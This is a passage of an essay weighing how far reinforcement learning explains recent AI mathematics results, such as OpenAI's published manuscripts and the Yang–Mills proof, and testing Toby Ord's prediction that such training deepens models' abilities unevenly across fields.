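The average result in the October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take 60,000 hours. If RL raised the success rate to one in two, two attempts would usually be enough. RL would then save an enormous amount of computation, but it would not be strictly necessary. If the original success rate were as low as the base model's in the earlier 20-step example, the developers would in practice need RL or some other training.

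OpenAI's trained model may not rely on huge numbers of attempts. According to Engadget, the company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the model must have had a reasonable chance on many of the problems it solved, because problems with a success rate of one in 10,000 would almost never be among them. Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until other people can use the model. Even if true, it doesn't show how often the model would have succeeded before RL.

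In a separate project, researchers let AI agents try 353 open Erdős problems and used Lean to check the proofs. Their best agent solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler program, in which a language model wrote proofs and Lean checked them, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. The experiment didn't compare models with and without RL, so it doesn't show how much of the language model's own skill came from RL.

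### What people had already supplied

Some of the new mathematics depends heavily on earlier human work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof needed skilled labour more than a new idea, and a fast, tireless imitator of mathematicians could supply much of that labour.

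But the model would have to be extremely reliable. If each of 1,147 pages had a 1% chance of containing a fatal error that the model failed to fix, the proof would be sound about once in 100,000 attempts. With a 0.1% chance per page, it would be sound about 32% of the time. In experiments on smaller models, RL is good at making rare successes common, so it could have been essential to this proof even if it contributed none of the central ideas. Witten thinks the other half of the problem, for which the model had no such foundation to build on, is probably still far from a solution.

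Byrnes gives a similar account of the unit-distance result. He thinks mathematicians who study it learn something new the way they would learn a stranger's name, because it fits the concepts they already have. This is consistent with his view that the concepts came from imitation.

The later manuscripts are harder to fit into this account, because even experts struggle to read some of them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Byrnes would expect a system transformed by RL to produce unreadable work. Bad writing is a simpler explanation, though, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop". Mathematicians will be able to tell which explanation is right when they have rewritten more of the proofs in their own terms. If the proofs turn out to need only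 familiar methods, Byrnes's account will look stronger.

These results are good evidence that RL is useful, but weak evidence that it is necessary. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can do comparable mathematics without RL, or without copying another model that was trained with it. This may be because it can't be done, or because no company has a reason to try, since a developer with a working RL system gains little by spending the same money on a version without it.

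### Deep in some fields, shallow in others?

These systems can help test Ord's prediction that RL will greatly deepen models' abilities in the areas companies train on but improve them little elsewhere. If he is right, a higher score on a targeted benchmark is weaker evidence of a model's general ability than it once was, as he notes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article.

Mathematics fits the first half of his prediction. Its rules are precise and its results are easy to check, companies have trained models on it heavily, and it is where models have gone furthest beyond people. When OpenAI described an earlier result by GPT-5.2, it also suggested that its models would be most useful in fields with axiomatic foundations, such as mathematics and theoretical computer science. It added that the models were not independent researchers and that expert judgement remained essential.

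Within mathematics, however, progress has been broad. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and equations related to fluids among the subjects. This range would be surprising if RL improved only the exact kinds of problem in its training set, unless that set was just as broad. OpenAI hasn't published its list of training tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether it was. Ord's prediction is hard to test without such a list, because almost any success could be attributed afterward to the company having targeted that area.

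The manuscripts allow a more revealing comparison between proofs, which a program can check, and explanations, which a reader has to judge for clarity. The proofs seem to have improved much more than the explanations, as Ord's hypothesis would suggest. The contrast isn't perfect, since Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

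Judging which results matter is another skill that has no automatic check. Computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication appeared to contain an even deeper result about how large a circuit must be to tell whether a list contains duplicates. Researchers had been stuck on that kind of problem since the early 1970s. The paper used the result only as a step towards its main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't announced it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed. If the result holds, the system produced a major theorem without presenting it as one. This is one case, and independent experts haven't yet confirmed the proof.

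Persuasion looks like an exception to the idea that models can excel only where a program can verify their answers, because AI surpassed the best people in the study without such a check. It is less of a problem for Ord's view that breadth comes from pretraining, since AI's advantage seems to have come from wide knowledge and fast writing. It would count against his view only if the improvement came from RL on something else, such as mathematics. The limited evidence on whether RL on one task improves other abilities supports his view. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small model by RL on one task, its scores on unrelated tests barely changed.

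The link between automatic checks and superhuman performance could also have more than one cause. A checker can supply rewards during training, pick out the successes from many attempts afterwards, and prove to outsiders that a success is real. Only the first use requires RL. The third affects which successes become known. Verifying a Lean proof takes little work once someone has confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues needed 18,978 conversations to establish that AI was more persuasive than people. Models may already be better than people at other things that are equally hard to measure, so some of the apparent unevenness in their abilities may come from differences in how easily those abilities can be measured.
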